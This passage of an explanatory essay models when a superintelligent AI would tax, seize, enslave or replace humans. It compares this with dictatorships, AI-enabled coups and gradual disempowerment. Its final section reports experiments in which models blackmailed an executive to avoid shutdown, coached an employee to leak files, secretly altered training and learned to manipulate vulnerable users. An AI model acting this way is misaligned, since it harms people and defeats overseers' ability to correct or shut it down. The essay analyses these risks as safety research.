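Let *S* be what the AI gains by seizing everything once, *T* the tax it could collect every year, and *s* the little it could take each year from people it had ruined. As in the earlier section on goals, *γ* is the discount factor. Taxing people for ever is worth

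*T* + *γT* + *γ*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *γ*),

and seizing everything is worth

*S* + *γs* / (1 − *γ*).

The AI taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *γ* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *γS* + *γs*, which rearranges to

*γ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 60/90, or about 0.67, for taxing to be worth as much as seizing. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190, so the AI taxes. With a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110, so it seizes. People are safer if plunder would leave them unable or unwilling to work. If the AI could still take 30 units a year from them afterwards instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.86.

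Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Even a long-lived AI can lose power, though. If it sees a 40 percent chance each year of losing its territory to a rival, it should value next year's tax at no more than 60 percent of the full amount, however patient it is, so it seizes instead of taxing.

Rapid growth has the same effect. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that robots building other robots might double their number in about a year. If an AI can turn one unit of seized metal into two units of machinery by next year, a unit of tax that arrives next year is worth half a unit now. Growth this fast can't last forever, but an AI might take everything people have before growth slowed.

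Some researchers hope to make AI safer by giving it short-term goals. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI with power over people would plunder them. But in the earlier production example, an AI that cared only about the next five years had no reason to seek control. A short-sighted AI may be less likely to spend years gaining power, but more dangerous if it already has power.

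Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit itself, for instance by fixing its tax rates in advance or capping its share, so that people would invest and produce more. Olson saw that subjects never quite believe such promises from a human ruler who can overrule every judge, because nobody can enforce them. People would have at least as much reason to doubt the promises of an AI that none of them could punish.

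### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take people's zinc, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to it, so it gains no future tax by holding back. But people move first, and they can choose to produce only enough for their own needs. An AI that wants more must pay them in advance to produce it. People keep their side of the deal because, if they took the money and produced nothing, the AI would take what little they have. Thompson adapts the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits.

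The AI has to wait for delivery, so getting zinc from people is worthwhile only if the zinc's discounted value is at least the value of ignoring people and doing something else. If the zinc is worth 60 on delivery and ignoring people is worth 45, the discount factor over the wait must be at least 0.75.

Thompson says that people are worse off here than under the monopolist, but this isn't obvious from his own payoffs, because a patient AI pays for its zinc in this case, while the monopolist takes it without paying. The greater weakness is that he assumes people can safely refuse to produce. An AI strong enough to take all the zinc in the world could also threaten anyone who refused to mine it.

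### Replacing the taxpayers

Thompson concludes that an AI will confiscate everything only if enforcement, escape and patience all fail to prevent it. His comparison omits the possibility that the AI seizes everything and replaces people with machines. The following extension adds that possibility.

Let *R* be what the machines yield each year after their upkeep, starting the year after the seizure. Replacing people is then worth

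*S* + *γR* / (1 − *γ*),

and the AI prefers it to taxing if

(1 − *γ*) × *S* + *γ* × *R* > *T*.

The left side is a weighted average of *S* and *R*. *S* is always greater than *T*, because the AI gets more in the first year by taking everything than by taking a part. If *R* is also greater than *T*, the average is too, so the AI replaces people at every level of patience. The table uses the earlier values of 100 for *S*, 40 for *T* and 10 for *s*.

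| Discount factor | Tax people | Seize and leave people in ruins | Seize and replace, *R* = 30 | Seize and replace, *R* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 130 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 220 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 370 | 550 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 3,070 | 5,050 |

If machines yield 50 a year, the AI's patience no longer protects people from being replaced. At a discount factor of 0.9, replacing them is worth 550 and taxing them is worth 400, and the gap widens as the AI becomes more patient. Replacement can be worth more even when the machines yield less than the tax. At a discount factor of 0.8, the AI does better with machines that yield 30 a year than with a yearly tax of 40, because it also keeps what it seized from people.

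At a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would spend up to 150 units on building machines rather than continue taxing people. The machines may also not exist yet, and the forecasts in the previous section for when they will range from a few years to most of a lifetime. An AI that expects them in ten years does best to tax people until then and replace them afterwards, a plan worth about 452 units at the start. For those ten years it would behave exactly like Thompson's patient ruler. It might build schools and hospitals, as long as they eventually returned at least as much as they took to build.

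Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient AI, which he says would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But an AI that needs no human labour may still want the metal and land people own, and it could take these instead of accepting them as payment. People's willingness to pay would help only if they had something the AI could not get by force.

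### Comparative advantage

Thompson explains in a footnote why a superintelligence would want zinc mined by people. The superintelligence might be better than people at everything, including mining, but thinking about zinc would leave it less thought for designing spacecraft. People have less valuable things to do, so by David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, it makes sense to leave the mining to them.

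Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on the Earth's sunlight illustrates the principle of comparative advantage with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and all 60 buns, then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45. Trade saves both countries time, even though Freedonia makes hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does.

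Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it compares trade only with leaving each other alone. It does not show that Freedonia would gain more from trade than from taking Sylvania's land. European settlers in America could trade with Native Americans but often took their land instead.

If a worker lives on a hectare of land and sells an AI 10 units of zinc a year for goods worth 2 units, the AI gains 8 units a year. But if machines powered by solar panels on the same hectare would yield 30 units a year, the AI gains far more by removing the worker. Ricardo's principle doesn't rule this out, because he assumed that both countries would continue to exist.

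The principle also implies only that people's work is worth buying at some price, which may be too low to live on. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains what the principle does and does not imply. One reader replied that the principle applies to a world of narrow AI tools, but not to one where AI can do whole jobs for far less than any human wage.

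Economists who expect people to stay employed attach conditions to that forecast. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms staffed by people and AI. In one simulation, AI firms enter the market and all fourteen people keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. People can remain worth hiring alongside superintelligence if their wages fall to match their productivity relative to AI and the price of computing, but still exceed what they could get without the job. In a market economy, people may have savings or a plot of land to fall back on, but an AI that owned everything would decide what they had without a job.

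*Discussion*, a commentary by the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), summarises a bleaker result by Pascual Restrepo. Once AI can do all the work that growth requires, more computing power is enough to expand the economy, whether or not people work. People could still earn something from their labour, but an AI that taxed them would get a smaller and smaller share of its income that way.

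Henry Thompson's argument about the AI's valuable time is therefore strongest early, while computing power is scarce. Later the AI could build more processors, or a simple mining machine that needs very little computing power. Defenders of trade reply that replacing a population would be a huge undertaking, and that war would destroy things both sides want. This gives people some bargaining power, but the AI would never concede more than it would lose by getting rid of them, and it would lose less as its machines improved.

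### Enslaved producers

Thompson considers what happens if the AI enslaves people, by which he means that it owns their output and does not pay them a market wage. He thinks his reasoning still applies. He expects a patient owner, acting out of self-interest, to provide food, healthcare and education wherever these increase people's long-run output, and to avoid torture insofar as it reduces output.

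That would rule out cruelty for its own sake, but by the same calculation, cruel punishment would be worthwhile if it made people work harder.

A clever AI might not want slaves at all. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that slave labour looks cheap but is the most expensive kind in the end, because people who can own nothing have every reason to eat as much and work as little as they can. Slaves also need guarding, and Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep captives, who could not produce enough beyond their own food to justify the effort.

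The historical evidence does not clearly support Smith. In 1974 the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slave plantations in the American South had been more productive than free farms, partly because overseers drove gangs of workers very hard. Other historians disputed their calculations, but plantation owners did grow rich, and inefficiency was not the reason they gave up slavery.

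Smith's argument is about owners who could not see everything their workers did. Whether an AI would gain more by taxing people or enslaving them would depend on how easily it could watch them. Suppose a free worker produces 10 units a year and pays 4 in tax. An enslaved worker produces only 7, and food and guards use up 2 units each, which leaves the AI with 3, so it prefers to tax. If automatic surveillance then cuts guarding to 0.5 units and catches enough slackers to raise output to 8, the AI gets 5.5 from each enslaved worker and does better to own people.

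Gregory Stock, whose book was covered by Live Science, gives a different reason for doubting that AI would enslave people: they already serve it. Companies and governments do build data centres and power stations for AI voluntarily, but they do so because they expect to profit, and they can still stop. If they changed their minds, an AI that wanted them to continue would need another method.

### Bees, monkeys and domestic cats

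Many strong creatures live alongside weaker ones and benefit from them. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, Brennan-Marquez argues that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander close to their young, which would be easy prey. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and catch rodents, which are easier to find near the monkeys, and the monkeys may gain some protection from other predators. People could wipe out bees, which sting, but protect them because they pollinate crops. Brennan-Marquez imagines anxious bees in 10,000 BC warning each other about the rise of humanity. Humanity did pose some danger to them, but they would have been wrong to expect the worst.

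An AI might find uses for people. If it wanted a rare orchid, it could build robots to search for it, or it could find the plants itself and hire people to dig them up. It might want human teachers to help it learn about emotion or taste. It might also keep people in case they became useful later, as Turchin argued.

Brennan-Marquez accepts that some of this would amount to farming people, and uses the word "domestication". He does not think this would have to be a catastrophe. Bengal cats no longer have to hunt for food, and he doubts anyone would call their lives disastrous.

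Bengal cats and honeybees illustrate instrumental control better than they illustrate freedom. Breeders created Bengal cats by crossing domestic cats with wild leopard cats, and they still decide which cats mate. Beekeepers move hives from farm to farm to suit the crops. These animals may live well, but people arrange their lives for human purposes. If AI systems would treat people in a similar way, human extinction is less likely and control over people is more likely.

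Brennan-Marquez also claims that superior ability does not change the odds of destruction. A more capable AI would find it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so he sees no reason to expect destruction more often than in nature. But the relative rewards of these options may change. An AI that removes people can use their land and metal, which it would forgo by avoiding them. Surviving species are also a biased sample, because they exclude the animals that people hunted to extinction.

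Being useful can be dangerous. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, notes that some people value pigs mainly for their meat and rhinoceroses for their horns. Pigs are numerous because people eat them, while rhinoceroses are rare partly because people want the horn. The difference is much like Olson's distinction between stationary and roving bandits. A pig farmer owns next year's pigs and so has a reason to keep breeding them, but a poacher who spares a rhinoceros leaves it for the next poacher.

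Van Belle also mentions a defence of game farming, which is that most of the animals would never have existed without hunters to pay for them, and that they live on open land with little disease and few predators until someone shoots them. An AI could defend its treatment of people in the same way.

### Restraint without freedom

Even while Thompson's conditions hold, they protect people's output, but they protect freedom only to the extent that it makes people more productive. Olson's theory has the same limit. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Cowen objected that some settled rulers, such as Stalin and Mao, may have sought personal power or something stranger rather than revenue. He added that a settled ruler has more to lose than a roving one and may resist reform more fiercely because he fears that richer and freer subjects would overthrow him.

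The first objection is weaker for an AI that wants only zinc, but the second applies to any AI that people could still threaten. Suppose such an AI values its future rule at 400 units, and that letting people build their own computers would raise its tax revenue by 4 units a year but give them a 2 percent chance each year of overthrowing it. The expected loss of 8 units a year exceeds the gain, so the AI bans the computers. It might keep open the schools that train miners and close those that train computer engineers.

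## How the scenario compares with dictatorship and other takeovers

Dictators have restricted printing presses, radios and foreign travel for much the same reason that an AI might close schools for computer engineers. But a dictator depends on other people in ways that a very capable AI might not, and usually wants things from them that would not interest such an AI. These differences are easy to miss, partly because fictional rulers such as Colossus encourage people to think of instrumental control as a dictatorship run by a machine. Instrumental control also differs from scenarios in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else, or in which AI ends up running the world without anyone seizing power.

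### Why dictators need people

A dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to turn up, and a regime can collapse quickly if enough of them refuse. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides after about a week of protests. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, was executed three days later.

A soldier risks being shot for refusing orders alone but is fairly safe if the whole regiment refuses. Dictators therefore pay their armies well and try to keep soldiers from learning how many others are unhappy.

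The economist Bryan Caplan studied the most extreme dictatorships in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Twentieth-century governments in Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere killed more than 100 million civilians. Caplan argues that these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary, fairly selfish people into willing servants of their rulers.

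The AI uses people in the managed towns for repairs and medical data. Their beliefs matter to the AI only if those beliefs affect their work or lead them to rebel. It would have no reason to starve a province to create a new kind of citizen, although it might starve one to test a compound.

Totalitarian regimes have also been short-lived. In extracts from the chapter posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

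He thinks a regime lasts only if each leader hands power to someone who shares the same aims. But as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall behind, and what these leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. He concludes that the main dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and any movement towards world government. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

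The researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This seems to make succession less important, but rulers who don't age can still lose power in other ways. In any given year, for example, a dictator might have a 9 percent chance of being overthrown and a 3 percent chance of dying naturally.

| | Average time in power |
|---|---|
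| Both dangers remain | About 8 years |
| No natural death | About 11 years |
| Chance of overthrow falls to 0.1 percent a year | About 32 years |
| No natural death, and chance of overthrow falls to 0.1 percent | 1,000 years |

Ending natural death by itself adds only about three years to a ruler's time in power. It matters far more once the ruler has little to fear from soldiers and officials.

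### Dictators who command AI

AI could replace many of the people who could otherwise overthrow a dictator. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that such AI would make lock-in possible, so that whoever held power could settle important features of the future for a very long time. An institution with unchallenged military and economic power could pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is.

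They go through several reasons why past governments have fallen:

- **Foreign intervention.** Other states invade, or show a regime's subjects that life could be better. A world government would have no neighbours.
- **Ageing and death.** AI systems do not age, and copies in many places would survive accidents and assassinations.
- **New technology and new values.** The printing press helped to spread Protestantism, for example. A regime that was far enough ahead would not lose its lead to a small group with a new invention.
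- **Rebellion.** Some rebellions succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, which a loyal AI army would not do. Others succeed even though the army fights them, but this becomes implausible if the regime is strong enough.

The regime's instructions would also have to stay the same. One safeguard is to store several copies and follow the majority. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent.

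This works for random faults, but not if the same argument or experience changes every copy's mind. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could restart an unaltered copy of the original AI to judge difficult cases. A very cautious regime could ban the kinds of philosophy that might change its values. They admit they cannot rule out every source of change, and that a stronger alien civilization could end the regime.

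They do not discuss whether rule by a misaligned AI would be equally stable. Such an AI could store copies of its goals in the same way, and it would not need to trust a human heir. But instrumental control lasts only while people are useful, and they could be useful for only the first ten years of a goal that the AI pursues for a million.

A would-be dictator must first gain power. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could help:

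1. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey that person alone, even when the orders are illegal.
2. Someone who helps to build an AI could give it a secret loyalty. If armies and ministries then adopted the AI, it could act for this person from inside them.
3. A few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking.

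All three reduce the number of people who have to join the plot and might refuse or expose it. But the plotters would depend on the AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that they would have to trust it to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to monitor it. A misaligned AI might keep the power for itself. If the AI handed the power over, that would be evidence that its developers had made it obedient.

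### Revenge, status and indifference

If a woman in the managed towns insults the AI, the AI has no reason to punish her unless the insult makes others less willing to work. A vain dictator might imprison both her and her brothers. But if she grows too old to work, the AI may have no more use for her, while the dictator may still enjoy having her cheer at parades.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards the view that an AI would be a less bad ruler than a human. It argues that evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, while developers try to reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can watch them much more closely. It adds that human rulers are more likely to be cruel out of sadism or revenge.

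The AI that seizes power may be very different from the average AI. Suppose that nine in ten AIs have values that score 8 on some moral scale, while the tenth scores −10. Among humans, nine in ten score 3 and the tenth scores −4. The AIs are better on average, at 6.2 compared with 2.3. But if only the worst in each group would seize power, people would be better off under the human than under the AI.

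Forethought accepts the general point, but doubts that a takeover would reveal this much about an AI's values. An AI might take over because its developers failed to make it respect the law and people's right to decide, but succeeded in making it care about human happiness. Forethought also admits that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for getting work done. Such training could produce an AI that used the future for things of little value to people.

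In a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader said that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human rule would probably be better on average.

How an AI takeover compares with a human dictatorship depends a great deal on the AI. Forethought's optimism is mainly about AI systems that have absorbed some human values. An AI with no concern for people would have no desire to hurt them, but it might torture hostages as a threat, as discussed under s-risks, and it might kill everyone once they were in the way. A human ruler who wants admiration needs living people to provide it. People would therefore probably be more likely to survive under the human ruler, but also more likely to suffer cruelty for its own sake.

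### Misuse weighed against misalignment

If developers learn to make AI do exactly what its users want, they reduce the danger from misaligned AI but give those users more power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the AGI alignment dilemma, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every kind of intellectual work. A catastrophe caused by misuse requires an AI that is at least fairly obedient, because a dictator cannot rely on one that ignores orders.

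Let *m* be the chance that a powerful AI is misaligned, *a* the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *b* the chance that people will misuse it catastrophically if it is not. The total risk is

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

If *a* is 50 percent and *b* is 10 percent, reducing *m* from 40 to 10 percent cuts the total from 26 to 14 percent. But if *b* is 60 percent, the same reduction raises the total from 56 to 59 percent. Better alignment reduces the total only if *a* is larger than *b*. This calculation treats both catastrophes as equally bad, although many people would consider extinction worse than a dictatorship.

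Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers could in principle find alignment methods that do not make misuse easier, but argue that many current methods plausibly do. To reduce the risk of misuse, they recommend making AI systems harder to manipulate, restricting what they can do and, above all, good governance.

International competition could make both catastrophes more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, start a war or lose power to the AI itself. A state with a decisive lead might be able to rule the others, but an AI that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". They note that some analysts expect spies or military countermeasures to make any lead short-lived. In that case, a race might endanger everyone without giving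 the winner much power.

### AI rulers that look after people

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines several futures in which a superintelligence has power over people. In one, an AI he calls a "benevolent dictator" runs a world without poverty or disease. The Earth has separate sectors for different ways of life, such as one for art and another for religion, and people may move between them. The AI watches everyone and enforces strict rules, including a ban on building a rival superintelligence. Many people are happy, but others find life pointless because they can't shape their society.

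A "protector god" also wants people to be happy, but intervenes so discreetly that many doubt it exists. It lets some preventable suffering happen so that people still feel they run their own lives. The "zookeeper" keeps some people alive in captivity, much as humans keep pandas, and these people resent it.

Unlike the AI in the managed towns, the dictator and the protector have human happiness as part of their final goal. The dictator still bans rivals as a means to an end, since another AI might stop it from looking after people. The zookeeper comes closest to instrumental control, provided it keeps people for a further purpose such as research. If it simply likes having them around, much as people like having pets, then keeping them is a goal in itself.

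### Losing power without a takeover

In 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and several colleagues published the "gradual disempowerment" argument, in which people lose influence without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, they have less reason to serve people. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that does not, and a government that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Together, such decisions can leave people with very little influence, even if each one seems sensible.

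Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if developers can align AI with particular people or groups. Civilization as a whole might pursue something like "growth for growth's sake", even though nobody wanted it. Duvenaud has also compared people with the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. Kings likewise lost their absolute power and became figureheads.

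Many aristocrats and kings went on living in comfort after they lost influence, so the comparison with them does not show that people would become poor. But they lost it to other people, who still needed food and had some sympathy for them. An economy of machines might not need farmland or a clean atmosphere.

This process could also end in rule by a few people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very harmful future in which human-level AI concentrates the world's wealth and breaks democratic institutions. The owners of AI companies might become extremely powerful without planning a coup.

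People in the managed towns lose their freedom because they are useful to AI, whereas in gradual disempowerment people lose power because they are no longer useful. Making people more useful to AI would therefore help with gradual disempowerment, but it could make the kind of control seen in the managed towns worse.

### The two endings of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows how quickly people's usefulness might disappear. In its "race" ending, China is close behind, so an American company and the US government ignore signs that their AI is misaligned. In 2028, high salaries draw workers to new industrial zones, where an AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers can presumably leave, so their situation is closer to employment than to instrumental control. By the end of the year, the zones produce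 a million robots a month.

In 2029, people realise they are obsolete. Most live on a luxurious basic income or pretend to do their old jobs, while a few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy. The American and Chinese AI systems have agreed on a joint successor, which waits until it is very sure of winning. In mid-2030, it decides that the remaining people are too much in the way of its factories and solar panels, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival.

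The AI later fills office-like rooms with engineered creatures that resemble people about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They look at readouts of its progress all day and excitedly approve of everything. According to the scenario, this satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier AI whose goals shaped its successors. The AI therefore wants the creatures' approval for its own sake. They do no useful work and have replaced people as a more convenient source of approval, which makes this a good example of an AI that wants something human-like rather than humans themselves.

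The programmer Vitalik Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives only one side the benefit of AI. A world that can invent such weapons should also have much better defences, so he thinks it is far from certain that everyone would die. His objection is strong if people have AI systems they can trust, but in the scenario the systems that advise governments are working for the other side.

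In the "slowdown" ending, researchers switch to AI systems whose reasoning they can read and build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee mostly uses the superintelligence to benefit people and lets the public use it. The committee also gives China's misaligned AI some resources in distant space in return for cooperation.

A real committee might not behave this well. AI 2027 warns that people who seized power with loyal AI could ignore the law, the public and even their former allies. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that this ending was harder to write because the writers wanted to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. *AI 202X*, a post on LessWrong, quotes their admission that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

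### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Ruler's motive | Need for people | Treatment of people | How long it could last | What could prevent or end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dictatorship | Power, wealth, status or ideology | Soldiers, officials and workers | From tolerable to murderous | Usually years or decades | Mutiny, succession or foreign rivals |
| Dictatorship through AI | The same | Little, once AI does the work | Depends on the ruler's character | Perhaps millions of years | Shared power over AI, or a disloyal AI |
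| Instrumental control | A goal that people can help or hinder | Labour, data or another use | Whatever serves the goal | Until people are no longer worth keeping | Alignment, or refusal to work while the AI needs people |
| Benevolent AI rule | People's good, as the AI sees it | No need for their labour | Comfort without self-government | As long as the AI keeps its goal | A right to overrule the AI that it cannot remove |
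| Gradual disempowerment | No single ruler or motive | Falls as AI replaces people | From comfort to neglect | Perhaps permanently | Laws that protect people's income and political power |
| Takeover that ends in extinction | A goal that people are in the way of | None, once robots can do the work | The AI kills them | Permanent | Alignment, containment or effective defences |

### Safeguards that cover several scenarios

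Some safeguards work against only some of these scenarios. Presidential term limits help prevent human dictatorship but don't constrain an AI that holds no office. Laws that give everyone a share of the wealth from AI could slow gradual disempowerment, but a hostile superintelligence could ignore them. Aligning an AI with its owners' wishes protects people against instrumental control and extinction, but makes dictatorship easier if the owners want to rule.

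Some tests for hidden goals could catch both an AI secretly loyal to a general and an AI with a secret goal of its own, because both would have to deceive the people testing them. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and require several independent groups to approve any major use of the most capable systems. These measures would make it harder for people to stage a coup and for a misaligned AI to gain power by winning over one ambitious person.

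Other measures can reduce one danger but increase another. Caplan values foreign rivals because they weaken totalitarian governments, but rivalry also drives the race that Rendall and colleagues fear. A world government could stop the race but might then become the dictatorship Caplan warned about. *Stable totalitarianism* similarly argues that global monitoring and enforcement could protect people from other disasters but also help a tyrant.

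A verified slowdown might avoid some of this conflict. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for an international deal under which companies would develop superintelligence slowly, perhaps over a decade instead of one year. Its supporters argue that this would reduce the risk of people losing their authority over AI or a few countries and companies gaining too much power. It would also give governments more time to respond to job losses. The proposal covers all the scenarios that depend on AI and leaves rival governments in place. Inspectors would need access to data centres, but not to everyone's private messages.

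Keeping essential jobs filled by people who can refuse to do them is an old safeguard, and it covers the most scenarios. Human soldiers can disobey a dictator, whether or not the dictator has AI advisers. Technicians who can shut down power stations have some leverage over a misaligned AI, and a government that needs human taxpayers has a reason to listen to them. But keeping people in these jobs becomes more expensive as machines improve, and rivals may not do the same. It also gives a misaligned AI a reason to control those soldiers and technicians, so they would need to be able to refuse together and to survive without the AI's help.

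## What present AI systems do to people who can help or hinder them

Some AI systems can already send emails, publish articles and hire workers, though none govern people. Researchers can therefore test whether a system will use or pressure someone when this would help it finish a task. Most of the evidence comes from simulations with invented people, but in 2026 some came from agents that dealt with real people.

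### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments on language models from several companies. Each model handled email for an invented firm and had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. VentureBeat gives a range of 65 to 96 percent for leading models.

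The models' written reasoning often treated the threat as a means to the assigned goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model whose goal was to serve American interests, and which wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". The executive mattered to the model only because he could stop the shutdown. Omohundro had predicted the same reasoning about shutdown for his imaginary chess robot.

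In a more extreme version, an executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that conceal crimes, says that models often let him die by not reporting the emergency. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived". The blackmail scenario was less far-fetched, but it too gave the model a damaging secret and news of its shutdown at the same time.

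heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on these dilemmas. A better score on a well-known test may therefore overstate how much a model has improved in other situations.

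An outside replication ran into a similar difficulty. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes tests of the blackmail scenario and of one in which a model could leak files to a competitor. Every model refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models mostly refused or hedged, and some answers hit a length limit before the model made a decision. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

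Models may also behave well because they detect that they are being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this detection in Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent.

### A frightened employee

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other kinds of misbehaviour in models from six companies. An AI auditor played the human characters, and the researchers read the transcripts. They adjusted the scenarios to find failures, so the failure rates do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

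In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a safety team at Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate how well a new model resisted misuse. Atlas complained to managers and at first accepted their decision to go ahead. After the launch, the head of evaluations resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared folder. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. In its private reasoning, Atlas then listed "human allies", including Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her job.

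Atlas sent Jenny the files and told her that researchers at other companies were praising the misleading result. It promised to give her every document it had if she decided to act. When she agreed to post an innocent-looking question where those researchers would see it, Atlas helped her write the question.

Atlas also told Jenny several times that she did not have to do anything and warned her about the risk to her career, and she had often contacted it first. Lynch and colleagues think Atlas's reasoning shows moral conflict rather than calculated manipulation. Many people would also agree that the company's claim deserved to be exposed. Still, Atlas got a hesitant person to do something it had no permission to do itself, and she would have suffered the consequences.

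Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count this sort of coaching, but they found that models themselves sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models.

In another scenario, a research team ordered training that the models had reason to consider harmful to the AI being trained. Models secretly altered the work in 12 of 240 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 11 of these. In nearly 90 other runs, a model interfered without permission but told the team. Each model had only 20 runs, so by the study's method for calculating error margins, a model that never misbehaved could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to 16 percent.

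### Learning whom to manipulate

Training can also teach a model to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on its customers' thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

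In a hypothetical example, honest replies please 70 percent of users, whether vulnerable or not, while manipulative replies please 95 percent of vulnerable users but only 20 percent of the others. Training a model to please users would then favour manipulating only the vulnerable ones.

| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.5% |
| Manipulative only with the vulnerable 2% | 70.5% |

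The gain from targeting is only half a percentage point, but training can pick up small differences over many repetitions. The problem would also be hard for the company to notice. If it read 50 random conversations, it would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none from vulnerable users.

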